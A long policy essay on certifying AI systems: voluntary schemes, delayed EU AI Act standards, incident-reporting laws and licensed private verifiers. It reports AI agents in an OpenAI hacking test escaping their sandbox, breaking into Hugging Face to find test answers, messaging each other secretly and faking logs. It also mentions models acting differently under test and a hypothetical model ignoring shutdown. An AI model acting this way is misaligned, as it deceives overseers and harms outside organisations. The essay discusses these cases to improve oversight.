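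CertifAIEd has four criteria: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* describes transparency as "clear, explainable design and operational choices", which an assessor would judge mostly from the maker's explanations. Bias is easier to measure from a product's behaviour. An assessor could give a hiring system pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and count how often the scores differ. It is unclear whether CertifAIEd's assessors run such tests, or how long a certificate lasts. IEEE also certifies individual professionals under the same name, so a buyer who sees "CertifAIEd" should check whether it refers to the product or to someone who works on it.

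All three schemes are voluntary, so a company with a dangerous product can choose not to apply, just as the makers of the cheapest e-bike batteries did not seek certification for them.

### European standards that missed the deadline

The European Union tried to avoid this by making the duties compulsory from the start. The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and set dates from which providers of "high-risk" systems would have to meet its requirements. High-risk uses include hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The law states the requirements in general terms, and technical standards are supposed to turn them into specifications that engineers can follow.

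Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write those standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

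The standards were late. *What happened*, by adamleonsmith, attributes the delay to their complexity, the standards bodies' limited resources, the need for consensus on an unusually large and diverse committee, and requirements with no precedent in existing international work. In January 2025, according to the European Ombudsman, a complainant who was writing a report on the process questioned the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on the committee, JTC 21. Adding more kinds of experts might well have improved the standards, but it would not have sped up agreement.

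In October 2025 the two bodies tried to speed up the development of standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft that did well in public consultation could skip the final vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. This resembles UL's approach to hoverboards, where UL published the first text before the arguments were over. The consultation on the draft of EN 18286 was due to open within weeks.

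CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard gained legal effect more than 26 months after the Act came into force and ten weeks after the first high-risk duties were originally due to apply.

By then the EU had moved the date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the deadline. Its preamble cites the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason for the change. It also blames member states' delays in setting up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act requires. Cobalt, a law firm, gives the old and new dates:

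| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Despite the postponement, transparency duties and the enforcement powers of national authorities still applied from 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

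In the United States, the CPSC had to wait for private committees before it could write its own rules, whereas the EU wrote its rules first and then found it had to wait for a private committee before it could apply them. If the EU had kept the original date, it would have been enforcing general language against companies that had no agreed way to comply. The delay meant that people applying for jobs through an AI system, for example, would wait another 16 months for protection. The episode also weakens the case for using deadlines to speed up slow committees, at least when a committee faces no consequences for missing them.

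The first standard to arrive, EN 18286, covers the provider's organisation. It specifies a quality management system, meaning the procedures by which a provider controls and documents its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", but it corresponds only to Article 17 of the Act. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are meant to follow. A company that already uses ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse some of its work, and BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* refers to a mapping between the two standards.

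Where the Act requires an outside certificate, the 2024 text makes it valid for up to four years for a stand-alone system and up to five for one built into a product. In Germany, the job of working out how to examine these systems falls partly to the TÜV companies, private inspectors best known for checking cars every two years. Jürgens (2026), in *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will*, describes how they fire hailstones at solar panels, expose batteries to extreme heat and drive over charging cables. Their joint TÜV AI Lab is trying to develop quality criteria and test methods for AI. The companies expect to sell these tests, so they have a commercial interest in finding some. As of June 2026, less than two months before the Act's original deadline, the lab was still working on how to tell whether an AI system deserved trust.

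### Ten months of standards work and ten months of AI progress

Delay matters more when the product is changing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it by giving the model tasks that people have also done. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these horizons double about every 3.6 months.

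UL 2272 went from an outline to a consensus standard in about ten months, which is fast. If the length of tasks that the best AI model can do doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about sevenfold in ten months. At that rate, the best model could go from two-hour tasks when the outline of an AI standard appeared to 14-hour tasks by the time a committee approved the text.

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. In January, one of the method's main authors listed its limitations and put the long-run trend at one doubling every six to seven months (METR, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for the original chart. The last column of the table applies each figure to the EU's 16-month postponement of its rules for stand-alone systems.

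| Doubling time | Growth in 10 months | Growth in 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 7 times | 22 times |
| 4 months | 6 times | 16 times |
| 6.5 months | 3 times | 6 times |

The faster rates fit recent experience better. The January post notes that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, or one doubling every three and a half months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, which would put the ten-month growth between about six and eight and a half times. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The reanalysis could not test whether the harder tasks had stronger human testers, which might also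 bias the doubling time.

The tasks are mostly software and research problems, and success at them measures ability, so a sevenfold increase in ten months does not mean that AI becomes seven times as dangerous. Harm also depends on what people connect a system to, what they allow it to do without approval, and how well its safeguards work. A more capable controller might make fewer mistakes on the simple jobs a building needs. A biased hiring system can do harm even if it cannot work for 14 hours. The products that UL certified may not use the most advanced models.

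Progress in daily work may also be slower than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares other people's extrapolations from METR's chart with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam is arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, but the gap is still a good reason not to treat METR's horizons as the length of job a company can safely hand over to AI.

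The comparison is more useful as a warning that AI tests could become obsolete before a committee approves them. Lithium cells burned the same way in November 2016 as they had in January, so the hoverboard tests still applied after UL's committee had spent months discussing them. If a committee designed AI tests around one-hour tasks, models could be doing seven-hour tasks by the time it voted, and it would have no test for those. Longer tasks involve more steps where a system can go wrong before anyone checks the result.

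AI might eventually help to write the tests as well, but there is little sign of it so far. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Designing a product safety test is a different job, but it requires similar judgement about what is worth measuring.

### Why a general-purpose model is harder to certify than a heater

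Engineers can list most of the ways a gas heater might kill someone because it has only one purpose. Hazards are harder to list for a general-purpose model, the kind behind a chatbot, which can both draft a contract and control a web browser. UL 3115 avoids this problem by tying each certificate to an intended use. That works for an agent that manages electricity in a data centre, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know all the ways customers will use it.

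A certifier also can't safely test a few uses and assume that the rest are similar. METR reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. One model that could do software tasks lasting hours had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee. A certifier who tested only programming would have badly overestimated that model's ability at other tasks.

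Showing that failures are rare is also difficult. METR's horizons use a success rate of 50 per cent, which is far too low to certify a heater as safe. A METR researcher estimates that measuring horizons at 99 per cent would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task length, and that far fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks could contain errors. Simple probability gives a similar number. A system that fails one task in 100 has about a 5 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of completing 300 unrelated tasks without a failure, so a clean run of 300 is fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Showing in the same way that the rate is below one in 10 million would take about 30 million tasks.

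Battery laboratories know the worst case, so they don't need 30 million trials. They force one cell into thermal runaway and see whether the fire spreads. If it doesn't, the cause of the first failure matters much less. For a general-purpose model, nobody has yet identified a small set of severe tests that would justify the same confidence about the rest of its behavior. A certifier can test for particular failures, such as giving instructions for a weapon, but passing those tests is weak evidence about failures nobody has listed.

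Even a large set of tests would apply only to the version tested. A factory is supposed to keep building the same heater, and an inspector can compare it with the approved description. But AI products change through wireless updates, as UL Solutions acknowledged when it launched UL 3115. The maker may also rent its model from another company, which can alter the product's behaviour without any change to the maker's own code. If the model changed every month and a new review took two months, each certificate would be two versions out of date when it was issued. Makers could hold updates back until the review was finished, but that would delay some safety fixes.

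Finally, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Unlike a heater, software can detect a test. In 2015 it became public that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests with software that ran its diesel cars' pollution controls fully only when it detected a test. A language model can behave this way without anyone programming it to, because it learns from enormous amounts of text and may respond more cautiously to a request that looks artificial than to one from a real customer. UL used to buy labelled goods from shops, partly solving the problem of makers who sent in unusually good samples. The equivalent for AI would be to test the product through an ordinary customer's account, without telling the maker, and compare the results with records of real use, which a certifier cannot do with the documents a maker submits.

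## Whether AI failures reach the people who write the tests, 2020–2026

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) made hair dryers safer partly because the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) passed on reports of people electrocuted in the bath. For a failure to improve a test, people have to notice the failure, report it, find its cause, share the cause, change the test and re-test products that are already certified. The hair dryer hazard went through roughly all six steps. The best-documented AI failure so far, a breach in July 2026, got partway through the fourth step, sharing the cause.

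| Step | Hair dryers | AI, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | Deaths in baths were hard to miss | Developers, victims and reporters notice some failures |
| Report it | The CPSC collected reports | American state laws require it only for grave failures; EU law goes further |
| Find the cause | Engineers already understood it | Mostly left to the developer |
| Share the cause | The CPSC told UL | Mostly at the developer's discretion |
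| Change the test | UL revised UL 859 twice | No known case in a certification standard |
| Re-test certified products | Dryers had to comply by October 1987 and January 1991 | A new version may need a new review, but a failure elsewhere does not trigger one |

### What developers have to report

California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), took effect in January 2026. New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law that requires incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The table's details of the New York law come from a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and those of the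 EU's AI Act come from the text adopted in 2024.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models |
| What counts | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with a model; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by its model | Nearly the same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
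| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days for high-risk systems; "without undue delay" for general-purpose models |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | National authorities, or the European Commission's AI Office |
| Publication | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised summary from 2028 | No duty to publish the reports |
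| Does a standards writer receive the report? | No | No | No |

New York's 72-hour deadline starts once the developer has a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, so a developer can't postpone the report by taking a month to confirm it. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room to argue about when the period began.

The American laws set a very high threshold for harm. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A single injury meets the threshold if the developer lost control of the model, but many ordinary failures injure nobody. None of the 52 hoverboard fires on record when the CPSC acted would have come close to meeting SB 53's definition of a catastrophe.

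The laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, though California encourages reports about smaller ones. An energy agent like the one UL certified in March might use a smaller model, and then neither state would require a report if the agent failed.

Even a standards committee that received a California report might learn little from it. The state's form has to ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The statute doesn't require the developer to explain the cause or name the safeguard that failed. A developer that finds out more later may amend the report but doesn't have to. New York's office can write rules that require information after an incident, which could fill this gap. The EU Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate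 a serious incident and assess the risk, but the EU has postponed these duties until at least December 2027.

Under SB 53, California officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The law doesn't mention standards bodies or laboratories. This fits its purpose, since lawmakers in both California and New York wanted to alert the government to danger. According to the New York State Senate's text, reporting "enables the government to monitor effectively" as new capabilities emerge. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use national and international standards, but it gives the people who write those standards no way to learn from the developers' failures.

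Nobody outside government can tell how many reports California has received, because the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) takes them through a confidential portal and they are exempt from public-records requests. Cal OES describes the portal in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the official register entry, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows no summary filed so far. The summary will not identify the models involved, as Johnson (2025) pointed out before the law took effect. In August 2026 the chair of the State Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local (2026).

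### The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026

In June and July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) described the incident as a security test that ran out of control.

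Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented" and said that one of the models was an internal prototype, which it had since deactivated. Its review also found a few cases where its models had used other people's accounts on outside services.

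The public heard about the failure within days, but not because of SB 53. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a State Assembly hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

He was probably right about the parts of the law that require an injury or a catastrophe, since nobody has reported either. The rule on deception is less clear. The agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group. SB 53 excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed this evaluation to measure hacking, not whether its models would deceive OpenAI. If the exclusion doesn't apply, the rule covers the deception only if it showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". A company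 could reasonably decide that it didn't, and under the law the company makes that judgement first.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, but it exempts most research and testing on models not yet on the market, so it is unclear whether the Act would have covered the prototype.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener was running for Congress on his record when he said this, but SB 1047 would at least have required yearly outside audits, which SB 53 does not.

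METR and Redwood published their findings in late August, about six weeks after the first disclosure. The public report on the McMicken battery failure took 15 months, and the one on Elkhorn took almost eight. But METR and Redwood had a narrower task. OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

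The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and that 700 joined the attack. A test writer could learn from this to look for groups of agents working together. But to require a safeguard, the test writer would need to know which safeguards failed and which would have held, and that was outside the investigators' scope.

### What changed after the breach

OpenAI tightened the configuration of its own systems, accepting that this would slow research, and said it was strengthening containment, monitoring and access controls. It also reported the software flaws its models had exploited to the software's maker, so that the maker could fix them for all its customers. Software security has long had channels for reporting faults to the people who can act on them, but AI certification has no equivalent.

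No certification standard appears to have changed because of the breach. The standards bodies adopted the EU's first AI standard, EN 18286, on 12 July, four days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, so the standard could not have taken it into account. UL Solutions does not appear to have revised UL 3115 in response, or to have re-examined the products it certified in March. It may have seen no reason to, since those products manage energy and buildings.

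The breach still suggests a change to UL 3115. As of May, UL Solutions was certifying products by reviewing the maker's documents, some of which may rest on records that the product itself produces. If an AI agent can fake its activity logs, reviewers need to know whether the product could have altered those records. UL could add that requirement without knowing how the agents got into Hugging Face.

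The effect on legislation is harder to judge. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In September the state enacted two laws on AI auditing, AB 1405 and SB 813, which WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes as setting up a framework for independent verifiers. Both bills dated from 2025, so the breach can't have prompted them, though it may have helped them pass. A month later state lawmakers were still calling for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026).

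### What a database of news reports misses

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, launched the best-known public record of AI failures, the AI Incident Database, in November 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. The database accepts alleged harms and near misses, so it can include failures far below California's threshold.

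The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of UL Research Institutes, has worked on the AI Incident Database with the Responsible AI Collaborative, the nonprofit that runs it. UL's researchers therefore know the database's records well, but UL Solutions is not required to consult those records when it revises UL 3115.

A database that depends on the press can record only what reporters find out. For five days in July, the public record of the Hugging Face breach did not include the developer or the model. Mission Local reported in September that Reuters had tied OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May. Until then, a search of public records for such failures would have missed the hijacking. The other account intrusions that OpenAI found in its own review might never have become news if it hadn't mentioned them.

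News reports also rarely contain what an engineer needs to reproduce a failure, such as the exact model version, its instructions and the tools it could use. Woodstove investigators had a similar problem in the 1980s, when fire departments almost never noted the type of stove. A reporter can find out that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but the developer has the records that might explain why.

Even the number of incidents is uncertain. Kevin Paeth and other editors of the database reviewed more than 750 incidents for a 2025 conference paper and found that some kinds of incident were inherently ambiguous and that uncertainty in the reports was unavoidable. If a chatbot gives the same bad advice to 1,000 people, for example, an editor could count one incident or 1,000. EPRI can divide its count of battery failures by installed capacity, but nobody publishes a comparable figure for how much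 people use each AI product. Test writers can learn from the database that a kind of failure happens, but not how often it happens or whether it is less common in certified products.

### When to test a certified product again

Because UL ties each AI certificate to one version and one use, any update in principle calls for a new decision, but a maker can't repeat a full assessment every week. The amount of re-testing should depend on what has changed:

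- **A new model version.** A newer model may do better on average and still fail a task that the old one handled. The certifier could repeat a fixed set of tests after every update and carry out a full assessment if the results shift.
- **New tools.** A model that can only answer questions might draft a bad payment instruction, while one with access to a bank account could make the payment. The model may be identical, but the assessment no longer covers what it can do.
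- **A new use.** An assistant that sorts office email might do little harm with a 2 per cent error rate. If a landlord uses it to screen tenants, the same error rate could wrongly cost people a home.
- **A similar failure elsewhere.** If one product fails, others with the same model or the same kind of safeguard may share the fault.

Existing rules cover changes to the model better than failures elsewhere. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" frontier model, but large developers decide how much change counts as substantial. They also write the report, in which they need only summarise their risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders were involved. The EU Act requires a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, though for many systems the provider carries out that assessment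 itself.

The Hugging Face breach shows why certifiers should take a failure at one company into account when assessing others. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own AI systems had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, so the problem was evidently not limited to OpenAI. A certifier that waited for each company to have its own accident would have acted too late in all three cases.

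To use this trigger, a certifier would need to know what is inside the products it has approved. Suppose it has certified 40 products, and 12 of them use a model that turns out to keep running after a shutdown command under certain conditions. If the certifier's files list the model, version and tools in each product, it can test those 12 for the fault within days. Otherwise it has to ask 40 makers which model they use and wait for their answers. UL's files on ordinary appliances already describe the approved construction in detail, so keeping such lists would extend an old practice. Makers would also have to tell the certifier whenever a supplier replaced the model.

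### Why downloaded models resist recall

If a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it from everyone at once, which a toaster maker cannot do with toasters it has sold. OpenAI withdrew its prototype by deactivating it, encrypting it and restricting access.

A developer has no such control over a model that people have downloaded. The file runs without contacting the developer, which may not know who has it. People can copy it, modify it and remove its safeguards. If the developer publishes a corrected version, nobody has to install it. A certifier can withdraw its mark from the old version, but that version will still work.

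The hoverboard recall had some of the same problems, since owners could ignore it, but a hoverboard battery eventually wears out, unlike a model file. Fewer people may use an old model once better ones are available, but anyone who wants it for a harmful purpose can keep it indefinitely.

Websites that host models can remove a faulty one, and cloud companies can refuse to run it. Like New York's ban on selling uncertified e-bike batteries, these measures do not affect what people already have. SB 1047 would have required developers to maintain a kill switch, but this could not have stopped copies on other people's computers. Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, now says that countless open models, many from overseas, are already available to anyone.

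Testing before release is much more important for downloadable models than for hosted ones, but that is not a reason to ban downloadable models. Hugging Face used open models to work out what had happened during the breach, and defenders benefit from having a model that no company can withdraw during an emergency.

### Reasons to keep failures private

Developers have legitimate reasons, including commercial ones, not to send every failure to a standards committee. UL's committees include manufacturers, so a report would also go to the developer's competitors. The developer could instead report the failure to a certifier's own engineers under a confidentiality agreement, and they could propose a new test without revealing its source. UL did something similar in the 1920s, when its tables of scores identified roofing factories by secret letters instead of names. Anonymity would be harder to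 preserve among the few companies that train frontier models, because a description of the failure alone might identify the developer.

Legal risk also discourages reporting. AI developers, like woodstove makers before them, worry that opponents could use their reports in court. New York's new office may share incident reports with the state's attorney general, who can seek penalties from developers. A developer that is unsure whether an incident qualifies therefore has a reason to decide that it doesn't. The penalty for failing to report is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but a lawsuit based on a report could cost far more. The $3 million maximum is 0.6 per cent of $500 million, the yearly revenue above which a developer counts as large under the law.

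The best argument against full publication is security, because a detailed account of how a model escaped its test environment could help someone attack a similar environment. Under California's law, officials must consider security and trade secrets before they pass a report on, and developers may leave sensitive details out of the documents they publish. But this risk is a reason to choose recipients carefully. OpenAI told the software maker about the flaws because the maker could fix them, and a test writer would usually need less detail than the maker did.

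Secrecy is also a problem even when the government gets the report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for future policy, and that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also lists how incident reports are sorted among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. An emergency office might sort reports by urgency, and so set aside a harmless failure that would be very useful to a test writer.

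Finally, a developer may not know why its model failed. A model has no broken part to inspect, and an early explanation may be wrong. UL could write its hoverboard tests before anyone had found the root cause because engineers already understood battery fires. With AI, a committee that acts on a wrong explanation might write a test that developers learn to pass without removing the fault. That is a good reason to label early tests as provisional and revise them as more failures are reported. UL can do this with an outline of investigation, but only if someone reports the failures to it.

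## Who chooses and pays the firms that check AI developers

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body, licensed by government, that assesses AI developers against safety outcomes the government has set. An IVO could inspect a developer's records and systems itself, so it would not have to wait for the developer to report failures. In most current proposals, the developer chooses and pays the IVO that will judge it.

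### Licensed verifiers that compete for clients

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which she wrote with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes dividing the work among three parties. Governments would require AI companies, including Anthropic, to buy oversight, and would police the market for it. Private regulators would compete to sell it. Each AI company would sign a contract with one regulator, which could then impose requirements and collect fines.

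Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed letting AI developers voluntarily seek certification from a licensed private body. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a developer's model could not sue the developer. The nonprofit Fathom turned this proposal into model legislation, according to law professor Weil's critical essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026).

Supporters argue that legislators understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and that a test written into law soon goes out of date. Fathom wants verifiers to compete and keep improving their methods, and wants the government to be able to revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves inadequate. The first standard for the EU's AI Act took more than 26 months to gain legal effect, which supports the argument about speed. A verifier that learned in August that AI agents had faked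 their activity logs could have been testing for this in September.

UL can already revise an outline of investigation that quickly. With IVOs, a government would also hold the verifier responsible for results. An earlier paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), argues that private regulators would compete on things like price and convenience rather than quality, because to keep its licence, each would have to show that it achieved the outcomes the government set.

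That works only if the government can measure the outcome. Suppose a strict verifier's clients have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient verifier's clients have a 1 per cent chance. After five years, the lenient verifier still has a 95 per cent chance of a clean record, against 99.5 per cent for the strict one. The government would learn almost nothing from these records until a catastrophe happened. It would have to judge the verifiers' methods instead, which takes the expertise it supposedly lacks.

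### Four schemes, and who hires the verifier in each

Two states, Congress and the White House have each produced a plan for outside firms to check AI developers. Weil says developers would typically choose and pay the verifier under the state and congressional plans, and companies hire their own auditors under the White House accord.

| Scheme | Compulsory? | Who selects and pays | Legal benefit to the developer | Status |
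|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813, as Weil describes it | No | The developer | A shield from lawsuits over harm | Disputed |
| Connecticut's pilot | No | The developer | Certification helps in court but is not a full shield | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| The federal FRONTIER Act | Yes, for the largest developers | The developer | None | In committee as of September 2026 |
| The White House accord | No | The developer | None announced | Signed in September 2026 |

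The sources conflict on whether California enacted SB 813, a bill backed by Fathom that called for the state attorney general to accredit the private verifiers. Weil wrote in late July that the bill had failed for the session, but the law firm WilmerHale lists it among the laws that California enacted in September. WilmerHale's account is the better guide because it is later. It is unclear whether the bill's shield from lawsuits survived.

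Connecticut's pilot lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs over several years. Virginia has only told a state commission to study the idea.

The FRONTIER Act would go furthest. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and that it went to committee on 23 July. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer would need an IVO if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The Commerce Department would license the IVOs, which would work as follows:

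- The developer must give the IVO unredacted records and access to its staff and systems. It can impose reasonable security rules, but the IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report.
- The IVO reports at least every six months. It sends the report to the department and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to get a finding softened first.
- The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems. The IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
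- If the IVO finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can suspend the model, initially for up to 45 days.

These powers are much stronger than those of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, whom OpenAI limited to 18 days of activity. An IVO would also study more than documents, unlike UL's reviewers under UL 3115. The bill counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a reportable incident, whether or not anyone is hurt, so the breach would probably have qualified. California officials decided that it did not qualify under SB 53.

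But IVOs would not start work for some time. The department would have 180 days to write its licensing rules and no deadline for licensing the first IVO. Once it had licensed one, developers would have a year to hire an IVO. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, a developer could still be without an IVO in July 2028, even if the department licensed one the day its rules were due.

The bill would also override new state requirements for developers on auditing, transparency and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) opposes overriding state laws on frontier AI unless the federal system meets minimum conditions. ARI wants government to check developers at first and hand the work to approved private firms only gradually, as a healthy market develops. It also wants government to keep the power to act when those firms fail, which the bill's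 emergency orders would partly provide.

### The White House accord

The voluntary accord will produce auditors much sooner. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed it in September 2026, committing to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration on 3 December, according to a White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

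Each company has until 31 December 2026 to set up its own safety team, engage an outside auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce how it will introduce controls. These include controls to stop models from getting into other systems "in unexpected ways", as happened at Hugging Face. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

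The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the minimum standards for the controls exist. Those standards are internal, so a company could set easy ones and pass. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadlines Stan lists also don't require a company to publish the audit or hire a firm with any particular accreditation. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an assessment firm alleges a "giant loophole" in the accord. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from a rule requiring them.

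The accord could still do some good, because an auditor with real access might find a serious weakness in January, at least a year earlier than an IVO is likely to under the FRONTIER Act. But only the company would have to be told about it.

### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Weil's main objection is that a developer who can choose among verifiers will choose a lenient one. He compares verifiers to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds. An agency that gave low ratings risked losing business to a competitor, which pushed standards down.

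A developer that chooses its own verifier can get a favourable verdict even if every verifier is honest, because honest verifiers can disagree about the risk. Suppose the government will accept a 0.6 per cent chance of catastrophe next year, and a developer asks three verifiers for a preliminary view. They estimate 0.5, 1 and 2 per cent. The developer hires the one that estimated 0.5 per cent and passes, although the average estimate was about twice the limit.

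The FRONTIER Act leaves a lot of room for such disagreement because a developer meets the Act's standard if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two verifiers could reach different but defensible conclusions about the same model if one accepts more risk because it expects the model to speed up medical research, while the other doubts the benefits.

The bill has some protections against leniency. IVOs would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding. Somewhat smaller developers would need only a yearly audit against their own safety plans, and the bill bans any payment for those audits that depends on the result. UL had a similar safeguard early on, when it charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed. For IVOs, the bill leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules to the Commerce Department. It does not stop a developer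 from replacing an IVO after a bad report, so an IVO paid a flat fee would still have an interest in being hired again.

Weil thinks the same arrangement works for UL today because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want strict tests. An AI system might instead attack a company that never bought it. The difference is not absolute, because New York's e-bike batteries endangered both their buyers and the neighbours, and demand for safety was still too weak to keep them off the market. This strengthens Weil's worry about harm to outsiders, but it also suggests that he trusts buyers too much.

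### Would the threat of losing a licence be enough?

Supporters reply that the government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence. In an exchange with readers of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball explains that under his proposal all of that verifier's clients would then lose their protection from lawsuits. Careful developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a verifier that also certified reckless ones.

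Ball concedes that revoking a licence would be very expensive for a state and that the harm would have to be "quite bad" to justify it. He sees this as an advantage because it would make verifiers care most about major harms. But it would also make officials reluctant to revoke a licence over sloppy work that had not yet hurt anyone. The CPSC has likewise hardly ever used its power to have a product declared an imminent hazard.

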